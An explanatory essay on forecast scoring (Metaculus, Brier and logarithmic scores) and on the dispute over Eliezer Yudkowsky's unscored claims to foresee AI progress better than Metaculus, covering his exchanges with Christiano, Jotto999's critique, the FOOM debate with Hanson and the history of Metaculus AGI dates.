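# Eliezer Yudkowsky's Claims to Out-Predict Metaculus and His Reluctance to Publish Numerical Forecasts

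## What makes a forecast scorable, and what is Metaculus?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He developed much of the early theory of AI risk and is best known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He has also compared his foresight about AI favourably with that of other people, including the forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events, but he has mostly declined to publish dates and probabilities of his own. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a post on LessWrong, objects that nobody can earn credit as a forecaster this way. Judging this objection requires knowing what makes a forecast scorable and how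 Metaculus users make theirs.

### How Metaculus works

Metaculus started in 2015, and its founders include the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up and forecast. Forecasters don't stake money, but they can earn leaderboard places, medals and, in some tournaments, cash prizes. A forecaster on the site may therefore be an AI researcher, a hobbyist with years of practice or a newcomer. Superforecasters are a narrower group who were among the most accurate on many short-range questions in scored tournaments.

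Some questions ask whether an event will happen before a certain date. Forecasters answer by moving a slider to a probability, which they can change until the question closes. Metaculus combines their forecasts into a community prediction. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, it keeps each person's latest forecast, gives newer ones more weight and takes the median. If three people with equal weight say 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the lowest forecast drops to 1%. This protects the community prediction from cranks, but a lone dissenter who turns out to be right also has almost no effect on it and gets credit only in a personal score. By default, forecasts lapse after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews them, so a forecast on a question open for thirty years can stand for three years without an update.

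Other questions are about when something will happen, including the best-known ones about AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a human can). The forecaster answers with a probability curve over a range of dates rather than a single date, and the site reports the dates by which the total probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. If the range has an open end, some of the probability can go beyond that end. A forecaster might put a quarter of the probability before 2032, half before 2041 and three quarters before 2065, with 8% after the last date on the scale. A newspaper that reports "Metaculus' date for AGI" is usually quoting the 50% date, so half of the probability lies later.

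Every question also has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Metaculus wants readers to be able to agree, before and after the fact, whether an outcome meets the rules. A question about the United States' score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 meets that standard, but "When will the United States collapse?" does not. Even carefully worded questions can go wrong. One asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026, and Metaculus had to resolve it as ambiguous because Facebook had added one before the question opened.

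The wording of a question about AGI matters a great deal because people define the term differently. One Metaculus question on a weak form of AGI asks for a system that can, among other things, pass a specified type of Turing test, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play. People who answer it are therefore forecasting when a system will pass those tests. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, wrote in a comment under Jotto999's post that his main doubt had been whether anyone would try to combine language and game playing in a single system. That doubt about what researchers find interesting could make his predicted date later even if he wasn't pessimistic about what AI could do.

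### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Metaculus reports that its community prediction is calibrated. It takes many forecasts to establish calibration, because chance has a large effect on small samples. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time.

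Calibration is not enough either. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them, and says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella. A score must also measure how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones to tell the two apart.

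The oldest such score in common use is the one Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In the rain example, the first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.15.

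The squaring makes the rule proper, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on whatever happened. For a six on a fair die, a forecaster would believe the chance is about 17%. Under this rule, reporting 17% earns 0.72 on average and reporting 5% earns 0.80, so the forecaster scores higher by exaggerating.

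Under the Brier score it does not. Let p be the probability a person believes and q the one they report. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 80%, 0.17 for saying 90% and 0.20 for saying 100%. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, includes the same proof and contrasts the Brier score with trading profit, which a trader can raise by staking heavily on near-certain events without predicting anything well. Winnings from bets therefore don't demonstrate foresight by themselves.

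Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are. According to Metaculus, the community prediction averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. That is far better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%, and roughly what a calibrated forecaster would get by putting 88% on one answer every time. Someone who scores 0.15 on a different set of questions is not necessarily a worse forecaster. A fair comparison requires forecasts on the same questions, ideally made at the same time.

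### The logarithmic score and bits of evidence

Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, traces the rule to a 1952 paper by Good.

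The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters a good deal. The drawback is a severe penalty for misplaced certainty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

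The logarithm also gives a simple way to compare two forecasters. Suppose Ann gave an event an 80% chance, Ben gave it 20%, and it happened. Ann's probability was four times Ben's, which amounts to two bits of evidence in her favour, since each bit doubles the odds. A reader who began with even odds on whose view was right should now be at 4 to 1 for Ann. If the event had not happened, the same two bits would have gone to Ben. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to the actual outcome, or equivalently the difference between their logarithmic scores divided by 0.69.

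Most disagreements yield less evidence. If Ann says 60% and Ben says 50%, and the event happens, Ann gains about a quarter of a bit over Ben. Ten such questions that all go her way add up to 2.6 bits, or odds of about 6 to 1. These gains can be added only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about AI that all depend on the pace of one trend are closer to a single question asked ten times, so Metaculus typically gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments.

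The sum also requires a number from both people. If Ann publishes 80% and Ben publishes only his low opinion of her forecast, we can't calculate a ratio.

Metaculus gives its users two scores built from these logarithms. The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. On a yes-or-no question, a 50% forecast scores 0, while an 80% forecast gains 68 points if it comes true and loses 132 if it does not. Each point is a hundredth of a bit of improvement over a coin flip. The Peer score is a forecaster's average lead over everyone else on the same question, and a lead of one bit is worth about 69 points. Both scores are averaged over the whole life of the question, with zero for any time before the user's first forecast, so someone who moves to the right answer years before the crowd gets credit for the lead on every day of those years. Yudkowsky says he has been early, and Metaculus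 rewards that if the forecast is on file.

### Vague remarks and wide distributions

Nobody can score a claim that something will come "sooner than people think". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who was partly defending Yudkowsky in the comments under Jotto999's post, summed up his position of a decade earlier as "AGI is really important and coming sooner than you think". That may be a fair summary of an attitude, but it doesn't specify what would count as AGI, whose expectations it is being compared with, how much sooner it will come, or how sure the speaker is. Suppose most people expect AGI in 2060. Someone who expects it in 2055 and someone who expects it in 2030 can both say it will come sooner than people think. If it arrives in 2031, both will seem to have been right, although the first may have thought such an early arrival very unlikely.

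Suppose everyone agrees on the event and takes the remark to mean that it will happen before the median date of the community prediction. The community gives that 50% by definition, so the speaker must give it between 50% and 100%. If the event comes early, the ratio of the speaker's probability to the community's is between 1 and 2, and the speaker gains between zero and one bit. If it comes late, a speaker who privately held 60% loses about a third of a bit, and one who held 99% loses more than five. Without a stated number, the audience cannot tell which applies, and the speaker can later remember the more convenient figure. An implied forecast, a belief that others infer from someone's remarks, is therefore some evidence, but a single remark about direction is very weak evidence.

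A distribution over dates can express great uncertainty about the future, which is a reason people often give for avoiding numbers. Someone with hardly any idea when AGI will arrive can put the middle half of the probability between 2035 and 2100 and leave a tenth for "later than the scale, or never". This forecast is vague about the date but can still be scored. If AGI came in 2031, it would score worse than the forecast of someone who had concentrated on the early 2030s, and much better than that of someone who had been sure of the 2080s.

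Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) tested this with a simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where the practical problem is predicting when a river will flood or a strong wind will arrive. Their simulated forecasters predicted when each of 10,000 products would fail. Each forecast's score was the sum, over every possible date, of the Brier score for the claim "it will have failed by then", so lower is better. A forecaster who knew only the general pattern of failures, and gave the same wide curve every time, averaged 1.37. One with partial information about each product averaged 0.95, and one with the most information averaged 0.50. A fourth had the most information too but habitually predicted failures too late, and averaged 1.00, slightly worse than the forecaster with partial information.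 (The logarithmic score reversed the order of these two.) The wide curve scored worst, but it was the best forecast she could make with what she knew, and false precision would have made her average score worse.

A forecaster who can say only "between 10% and 40% by 2035" has still said something that others can check, if only by scoring both ends. Such a forecaster might object that even a wide curve is too definite, because no single curve captures what they believe. The objection has some force, since classical proper scoring rules assume one precise forecast. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) deals with forecasters who do not have one.

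AGI may be decades away, but Taggart and colleagues show that forecasts can be scored before the event happens. Each date that passes without the event settles another claim of the form "it will have happened by then", and forecasters who gave those claims high probabilities already score worse. Scoring only the events that have happened gives misleading results. When the researchers stopped their simulation after four months and looked only at the 21% of products that had already failed, a forecaster who habitually predicted failure too soon scored better than the one whose forecasts were correct. The correct forecaster came first again once they used a rule that also counted the products still working. The same bias arises when people look back over the milestones that AI has already reached and ask who predicted them. This favours forecasters who tend to give early dates, unless the comparison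 also includes what they expected by now that hasn't happened.

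## What did Yudkowsky claim, and what is the charge against him?

Yudkowsky has made most of his claims to foresight after the fact, by comparing what happened with what he remembers expecting and what he thinks others expected. His wording varied a good deal between 2021 and 2025, and the charge against him fits some of his statements better than others.

### The claims from 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, about whether powerful AI would transform the world gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected change to speed up fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky expected a jump with little warning, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Christiano offered to bet on almost any topic Yudkowsky chose.

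Yudkowsky answered with a list of past successes. He claimed that he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate", a dispute that began in 2008 with Hanson, an economist who doubted that a single AI could race ahead of the rest of the world. He also claimed that his early judgments about the importance of AGI had "stood up generally better" than those of early effective altruists. He credited two other people with bold and correct predictions. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had predicted that deep learning would work and that he could conquer Go, and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, had predicted that simply enlarging language models would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky said that Christiano didn't need a bet to produce "a track record like this" and could "start to accumulate reputation" by writing down what he thought was bold and predictable about the next five years.

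Yudkowsky was using "track record" loosely, since he attached no probability to anything on the list. He was also asking Christiano for written predictions in advance while offering his own successes from memory. Yudkowsky's reason for not betting was that he thought they would both forecast the next few years by extending current trends, and would disagree only about what came after. Christiano replied that in that case Yudkowsky shouldn't say five years later that the world had turned out the way he said. This seems right, because if two people give the same probabilities, no outcome is evidence for one over the other.

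On 18 April 2022, after Metaculus forecasters had brought an AGI date forward by about five years, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs in proportion to the evidence) spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He said the better Bayesian had jumped ahead six years earlier. He wondered whether Metaculus would produce a saner forecast if its forecasters predicted what their own forecast would be in three years.

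On 12 May DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could handle language and play games, and the date moved again. Yudkowsky remarked on the "strange inputs other people require instead of the empty string". In programming, an empty string is text with no characters, so he meant that people could have reached the conclusion without new evidence. He added that he "didn't update off this".

Neither post contained a date or a probability. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In a December 2021 essay, he had also written that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median for AGI "well before 2050". That essay mainly criticised Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism. Cotra put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away.

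Yudkowsky returned to the essay in December 2025, in a thread on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He believed that Open Philanthropy had based its funding on badly reasoned timelines and on estimates of the danger that were far too low, and he asked insiders for evidence that he was wrong. He called his 2021 critique "clearly correct in retrospect" and said that, as he had predicted, it had barely affected the funder. One participant objected that Cotra's timelines hadn't obviously aged worse than Yudkowsky's. The participant conceded that Yudkowsky had never made official predictions, but cited his bet with Caplan and a December 2022 tweet that seemed to put his median for AI killing everyone in late 2028. The participant expected the short timelines of several prominent people in AI to prove much too short, in which case Cotra would deserve some credit for pushing the other way.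 Yudkowsky answered that a person can do better by saying "I don't know" than by saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had named a direction, "too long", only because people insisted on one.

Yudkowsky was defending two claims in that thread. The first was that Cotra's method could not support her conclusion. A reader can check this by working through the method, and the arrival date of AGI has little bearing on it, since a bad method can produce a good date by luck. The second was that her date was too late. This is a forecast, and Yudkowsky didn't say by how much. The later comparison of published forecasts addresses whether Open Philanthropy's numbers were in fact poor. The phrase "clearly correct in retrospect" covers both claims, so a reader convinced by his criticism of the method may give him credit for the forecast too.

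### Jotto999's argument

Jotto999 published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* on 20 May 2022, eight days after the Gato remark. It begins with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing in the markets and a recession may be coming, but that nobody can know when. Every time prices fall, the pundit reminds everyone of the warning. Since markets fall from time to time, the pundit will always have a fall to cite, and listeners can't tell from this whether the warnings were any good.

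A person who wants prestige as a forecaster, Jotto999 argues, has to meet four requirements:

1. They register their forecasts in advance.
2. They word them so clearly that people agree on whether the event happened.
3. They give probabilities, so that others can judge their calibration.
4. They make enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or a cherry-picked sample.

Yudkowsky's claims do badly on this test. His comparison with Hanson meets none of the four requirements, because it is an opinion formed afterwards about who did better in a long argument. The post of 18 April has a public date, but it gives no probability, and the only event in it is an implied further move by Metaculus. Its "6 years earlier" is also hard to check. Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, suggested in the comments that Yudkowsky meant 2016, the year he concluded that deep learning worked and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat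 one of the world's best Go players. That is a sensible reading, but the post cites no forecast from 2016.

Jotto999 also considers the excuse that Yudkowsky might not have time to forecast. Jotto999 answers that Yudkowsky was the one claiming to be more accurate, in the field he calls the most important of the age, and that he already follows the news about it, so he could just submit a distribution. The post closes by demanding that Yudkowsky open a public Metaculus profile, place forecasts there and start getting feedback before he mocks forecasters who accept scores. It also dismisses his stated reasons for avoiding numbers, including a fear that the numbers would be worse than his intuitions.

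The four requirements for prestige are strict, and evidence that falls short of them can still be worth something. A single clear numerical prediction would carry some weight, and Jotto999 later agreed that it was implausible that there was literally no information about Yudkowsky's foresight. The requirements are mainly there to stop people from counting successful predictions while overlooking failed ones.

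Suppose a commentator with no skill drops twenty vague hints about AI over several years, and each has an even chance of looking right later. On average, ten will look right, and the chance that at least five will is over 99%. She can build a reputation without lying by mentioning the successes and forgetting the rest, as most people would.

Suppose a listener wants to know whether she is guessing or has the skill to get 70% of such predictions right. Each hit multiplies the odds in favour of skill by 1.4 (0.7 divided by 0.5), and each miss multiplies them by 0.6. If he hears about only the ten hits and takes them for the whole record, he will conclude that the evidence favours skill by about 29 to 1. If he sees all twenty predictions, including the ten misses, he will find it favours guessing by about 6 to 1.

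A very good forecaster who only ever dropped hints would leave the same kind of anecdotes as someone who was guessing, so a listener can't tell from them whether Yudkowsky was guessing.

A comment under Jotto999's post is a good example of a prediction remembered as a success. The commenter, RHollerith, recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. RHollerith counted this as a success because the field advanced faster from about the time of AlphaGo. But he had never written the remark down until then, and presumably nobody recorded what else Yudkowsky said that evening. Jotto999 replied that nobody could score the remark, because nobody can say how far AlphaGo "was" a sign of progress towards something that did not yet exist.

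Yudkowsky replied to the post that his question of 18 April about Metaculus' future forecast was an implicit prediction that the date would move again within three years, and that the date had moved by a similar amount within a month. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", and criticized Jotto999 for leaving it out. He also admitted that it was "not a good look" to have understated his position again.

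Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, thought that this reply missed the point. If the Metaculus forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he had only been asking a question. More likely, everyone including him would have forgotten the tweet. Jotto999 added that Yudkowsky was treating a change in other people's forecasts as if it were the outcome. The question was about when an AI would pass certain tests, and in May 2022 none had. If the crowd moves towards someone's view, it may have learned something, or it may have overreacted to the news. Judging whether the move was predictable also requires the history of the forecast.

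### Did he "claim" a track record or "imply" one?

Jotto999's post originally said that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting track record. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this was an unfair exaggeration. He wrote that the opening of the post had led him to expect a tweet making that claim, which he would have derided, but the tweets Jotto999 quoted seemed much more reasonable to him. He thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

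Kokotajlo distinguished between thinking one's judgment is better and claiming a track record that proves it. He believed his AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, and said he had hardly any track record. These statements are consistent, since anyone who disagrees with a crowd thinks the crowd is wrong, and most such people have no forecasting scores to support their view.

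Jotto999 accepted the correction, crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied", but maintained that the implication was heavy, "especially what he said to Paul". "Implied" is more accurate for the two Metaculus posts, where Yudkowsky said he had seen things earlier and left readers to work out what this meant about his ability. But Jotto999 may have conceded too much about 2021. Yudkowsky told Christiano how to begin producing "a track record like this" immediately after listing his own successes, so he did claim some kind of track record, though he did not say it consisted of scored forecasts. The fairest version of the charge is that he used the term for something much weaker than what forecasters mean by it, while Christiano was offering him the chance to build a track record in the forecasters' sense.

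The first version of Jotto999's post also left out a bet that Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed on, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Garrett Baker, a commenter, pointed out that Jotto999 had known about the bet, and said this made him suspect that Jotto999 had selected the evidence. Jotto999 then added the bet. The omission doesn't affect the argument about the Metaculus posts, but Jotto999 should have included the bet in a post complaining about selective records.

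### Was he criticising one estimate or other forecasters in general?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a different defence. He argued that Yudkowsky had only said Metaculus was wrong about one unusually hard question, not that he could beat it on arbitrary questions. A physicist might think Metaculus was wrong about a question that depended on physics without being any good at predicting elections. Bensinger did not want people to give Yudkowsky much public credit, because Yudkowsky had never said how much too late the Metaculus date was. He later noted that Yudkowsky had at least stated the direction beforehand, with his "well before 2050", and thought this justified a small update in Yudkowsky's favour.

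Bensinger was also reacting to harsher tweets in which Jotto999 said that Yudkowsky was "conning people" whenever he claimed to have known that a development would come sooner than others thought, and that he should make a lot of Metaculus forecasts to show otherwise. Bensinger found this a wild response to a complaint about a single number. Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky did not have to beat anyone on arbitrary questions or use Metaculus at all. If he thought one estimate was wrong, he could set the sliders to his own estimate and post a screenshot. Jotto999 said that even a confidence interval on some other site would be a great improvement. This demand is much more modest than the one in the tweets, and it seems reasonable unless Yudkowsky is right that putting numbers on his intuitions would make them worse.

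Bensinger's reading fits the May post better than the April one. A remark about what it means "to be a slightly better Bayesian" over an entire life covers more than one estimate. It describes a general difference between Yudkowsky and other people, with Metaculus as the latest example. Another commenter, MondSemmel, pointed out that the remark insulted nobody by name and called the updates predictable, not the people. That answers a complaint about manners, but the remark still compares Yudkowsky favorably with others.

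Christiano's objection to Bensinger's defence was stronger, because Yudkowsky had criticised his work directly. He said Yudkowsky had claimed "not once but many times" to be better at predicting things than other people, and had offered this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. His main example was Yudkowsky's remark that Christiano's essay on the pace of AI progress persuaded the sort of person who "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". (GPT-3 was OpenAI's language model of 2020, and AlphaFold 2 was DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.) Christiano also pointed to the title of Yudkowsky's essay on Cotra's report, in which Yudkowsky called her kind of forecasting "the trick that never works". Christiano argued that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work has to say what works better and be willing to compare the two.

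Christiano also recalled successful predictions. He wrote that in 2013 he had already expected, by extending a trend, that a program would beat the best human Go players within a few years. In discussions inside OpenAI, he had given at least a 25% chance that enlarging language models would work as well as it did with GPT-3. He believed that Yudkowsky had thought both less likely. But he said that other people shouldn't find these recollections particularly convincing, and that he offered them only to explain why he disagreed. Each man remembered being less surprised than the other by some of the same events, and outsiders had no way to decide between their accounts.

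Christiano's examples make the charge more serious than the Metaculus posts alone would, because in them Yudkowsky argues that his opponents' reasoning is bad on the grounds that people who reason like them were surprised and he was not. Nobody has to prove a private belief that they saw something coming, but once they use it against someone else's reasoning, that person is entitled to ask who was surprised and by how much. Answering that requires probabilities from both sides.

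The charge also applies to many people besides Yudkowsky. David Manheim, who later reviewed Jotto999's post, agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky. He wrote that almost none of the confidence that people in the same community place in predictions comes from calibration data, and that relatively few of them have a meaningful forecasting record.

### Who won the debate with Hanson?

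Of the successes Yudkowsky listed in 2021, his debate with Hanson has the most surviving evidence. The two men argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and in person in 2011, and their texts fill a volume of about 700 pages. They used "FOOM" to mean an AI improving itself so fast that within weeks or hours it is far more capable than anything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely. Hanson expected improvements to spread through the whole economy, with no single project far ahead, and thought computer emulations of human brains might come before AI programmed by people.

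In the comments under Jotto999's post, Christiano credited both Yudkowsky and Hanson. He thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect more from AI, and sooner, than Hanson, who had suggested a timeline of about 300 years by a method Christiano found crazy. Yudkowsky also looked unusually good on whether progress would come from general methods or from separate engineering for each skill. In Hanson's favor, the debate was about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world, and by 2022 the leading AI projects cost billions of dollars, several laboratories had roughly equal methods, and most gains came from scale and engineering. AI systems had also spent longer at a mediocre human level than Yudkowsky's picture suggested, and companies were selling their AI coding tools rather than keeping them secret to get ahead, much as Hanson would have expected. Christiano said Yudkowsky did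 not clearly have the upper hand on FOOM itself, but thought his view had been the better one across his disagreements with Hanson as a whole.

One of Yudkowsky's main critics partly agreed with the claim that he had come off better. But that verdict depends on how much each point counts, which the two debaters never settled in advance. Individual points were also hard to judge. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3, which was not so far from a small group. Christiano replied that neither model was anywhere near taking over the world. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on the contributors' list for GPT-4, and Habryka agreed that this was evidence against him.

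Ben Garfinkel used the same debate as evidence against Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which appeared a month after Jotto999's post. He quoted Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has a deep insight and writes an AI that can reprogram itself. He also noted that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, had suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel thought that such an extreme forecast needed far stronger reasons than Yudkowsky had given, and that the importance of computing power and data since then had counted against it. He granted that the matter was not yet settled and that Hanson had not foreseen deep learning either. He also said that he had deliberately chosen examples that made Yudkowsky look bad, and that a full survey would be more favorable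 to him.

Bensinger complained that Jotto999 had shared Garfinkel's post approvingly, although it used the kind of informal evidence that Jotto999 refused to accept in Yudkowsky's favour. Jotto999 replied that when people without forecasting scores claim to have anticipated things well, others may reasonably point to remarks of theirs that seem wrong. This is a fair answer to a boast, but it would not be fair to conclude from it that Yudkowsky is a bad forecaster, because picking out twenty-year-old misses is as selective as picking out hits.

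*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong review, is the most systematic attempt to settle the contest. It searched the volume for predictions that the next fifteen years had tested, and asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Yudkowsky won clearly on Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which Hanson had thought promising and Yudkowsky had dismissed as mostly bogus. Yudkowsky also won, by less, on whether programmed AI would come before brain emulations. Hanson won on whether AI designs would converge, letting developers pass knowledge and improvements from one system to another. He also won on computing power, where Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that other weightings could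 give anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson.

Christiano and other readers disputed several of these decisions. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about shared knowledge, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch and reuse very little. Another argued that algorithms had mattered more than hardware, and thought that researchers in 2008 would have got a long way on the machines they had if they had been given today's papers. Davis had already warned, under Jotto999's post, that explaining afterwards why one's own view was "less surprised" is not much harder than rationalising the view in the first place, though he considered Hanson's optimism about Cyc plainly refuted.

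Hanson and Yudkowsky would have avoided most of this dispute if, in 2008, they had each given a numerical range for how much computing power the leading AI system of 2020 would need and how many people would build it. Readers would still have disagreed about FOOM, but they could have checked whose forecasts were closer on those two questions.

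## Did Metaculus's AGI date move in a predictable direction?

In April 2022, Yudkowsky implied that Metaculus's predicted date for AGI kept moving in a direction that a slightly better reasoner could have predicted. If he was right, the forecasters could easily have improved their forecast. Metaculus keeps its forecast history, so people can check this complaint. In arguments over his posts, people often confused this question with whether he deserved credit for noticing the pattern.

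### When is a predictable change a mistake?

A forecaster who expects to raise her probability next year should raise it now. If she gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2040, but is sure that the coming year's news will raise this to 40%, she already has reason to say 40%. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a comparison of researchers' timelines, gives the usual summary: "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update."

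That is slightly too strict. Her probability today only has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she gives an event 10%, and thinks next month's news has a 90% chance of lowering this to 5% and a 10% chance of raising it to 55%. The average is still 10%, so she has made no mistake, even though she knows her probability will probably fall.

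The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not strictly to a median date, which is what Yudkowsky was watching. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 60% chance in 2060, so that his median is 2060. He thinks a coming experiment is equally likely to raise the chance of 2030 to 60% or lower it to 20%. The average of those is 40%, as the rule requires. But his median will either move to 2030 or stay at 2060, so he knows in advance that it could get earlier but not later.

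A median can also drift later without the forecaster making a mistake. If AGI has the same 5% chance of arriving every year, the median wait is always about 14 years. A forecaster in 2022 would give a median of 2036, and if AGI hadn't arrived by 2023, she would move it to 2037. In 2022, she could already be about 95% sure she would make that change. Few people believe the chance is constant, but any forecaster has to rule out dates as they pass, which makes the median later unless new evidence for an earlier date offsets this.

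### The two dates from 2020 to 2026

Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, and people often quote one as if it were the other. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI and involves the Turing test, the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stricter one is about general AI and also requires robotic abilities, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. Because robotics lags behind other AI, a system might do most remote office work before it met the stricter criteria. But *Shrinking AGI timelines* also says that a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

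Metaculus's date for weakly general AI had swung widely before Yudkowsky commented on it. It was around 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*. A commenter on Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, noted that it was 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. On 12 April 2022, Leong reported that it had just dropped six years to 2036. Leong called it only the AGI date, but the figure and the commenters' descriptions of the criteria fit the weakly general question.

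By 18 April 2022, Metaculus's AGI date was 2033. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history and linked it to three developments. OpenAI had presented DALL-E 2, which makes images from descriptions, and Google had presented PaLM, a large language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had suggested that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training their models more efficiently. The post called it odd that this news had halved the remaining time to AGI, from about twenty years to ten, when the past decade had seen four or five equally exciting developments. According to Yudkowsky, the date fell by about as much again in May, after DeepMind announced Gato.

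The stricter question's date was more than a decade later. On 20 April 2022, a commenter in the forum thread *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* gave its median as 2045, with a 25% chance by 2032 and a 75% chance by 2067. In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that Metaculus put weakly general AI a little over two years away and general AI about ten.

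Since then, the forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later, because the date forecasters gave in 2023 passed without a system that met the criteria. One Metaculus listing showed 23 June 2028, and a later one, from about mid-2026, showed 3 September 2027. The date for the stricter question also moved two years later during 2025, then moved earlier.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI (stricter) | Source |
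|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | | The Decoder |
| 2020 | | about 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | comment on Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | comment on Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| 20 April 2022 | | 2045 | *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* |
| July 2022 | | June 2036 | comment on Jotto999 |
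| September 2022 | | July 2043 | comment on Jotto999 |
| March 2023 | mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
| Early 2025 | | about 2031 | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Metaculus's date for weakly general AI had been falling as of August 2020, but it then rose by 15 years. By April 2022 it was roughly back where it had been in 2020. This looks more like forecasters changing their minds back and forth than gradually moving towards a conclusion Yudkowsky had reached years before.

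### Was the April post "a successful advance prediction"?

Yudkowsky based his claim on his April 2022 question about where the forecast would be in three years, and on the date moving even earlier a month later. The median on the stricter question also moved about 14 years earlier between April 2022 and early 2025. The date for weakly general AI later rose, but in mid-2026 it was still at least five years earlier than on the day he posted.

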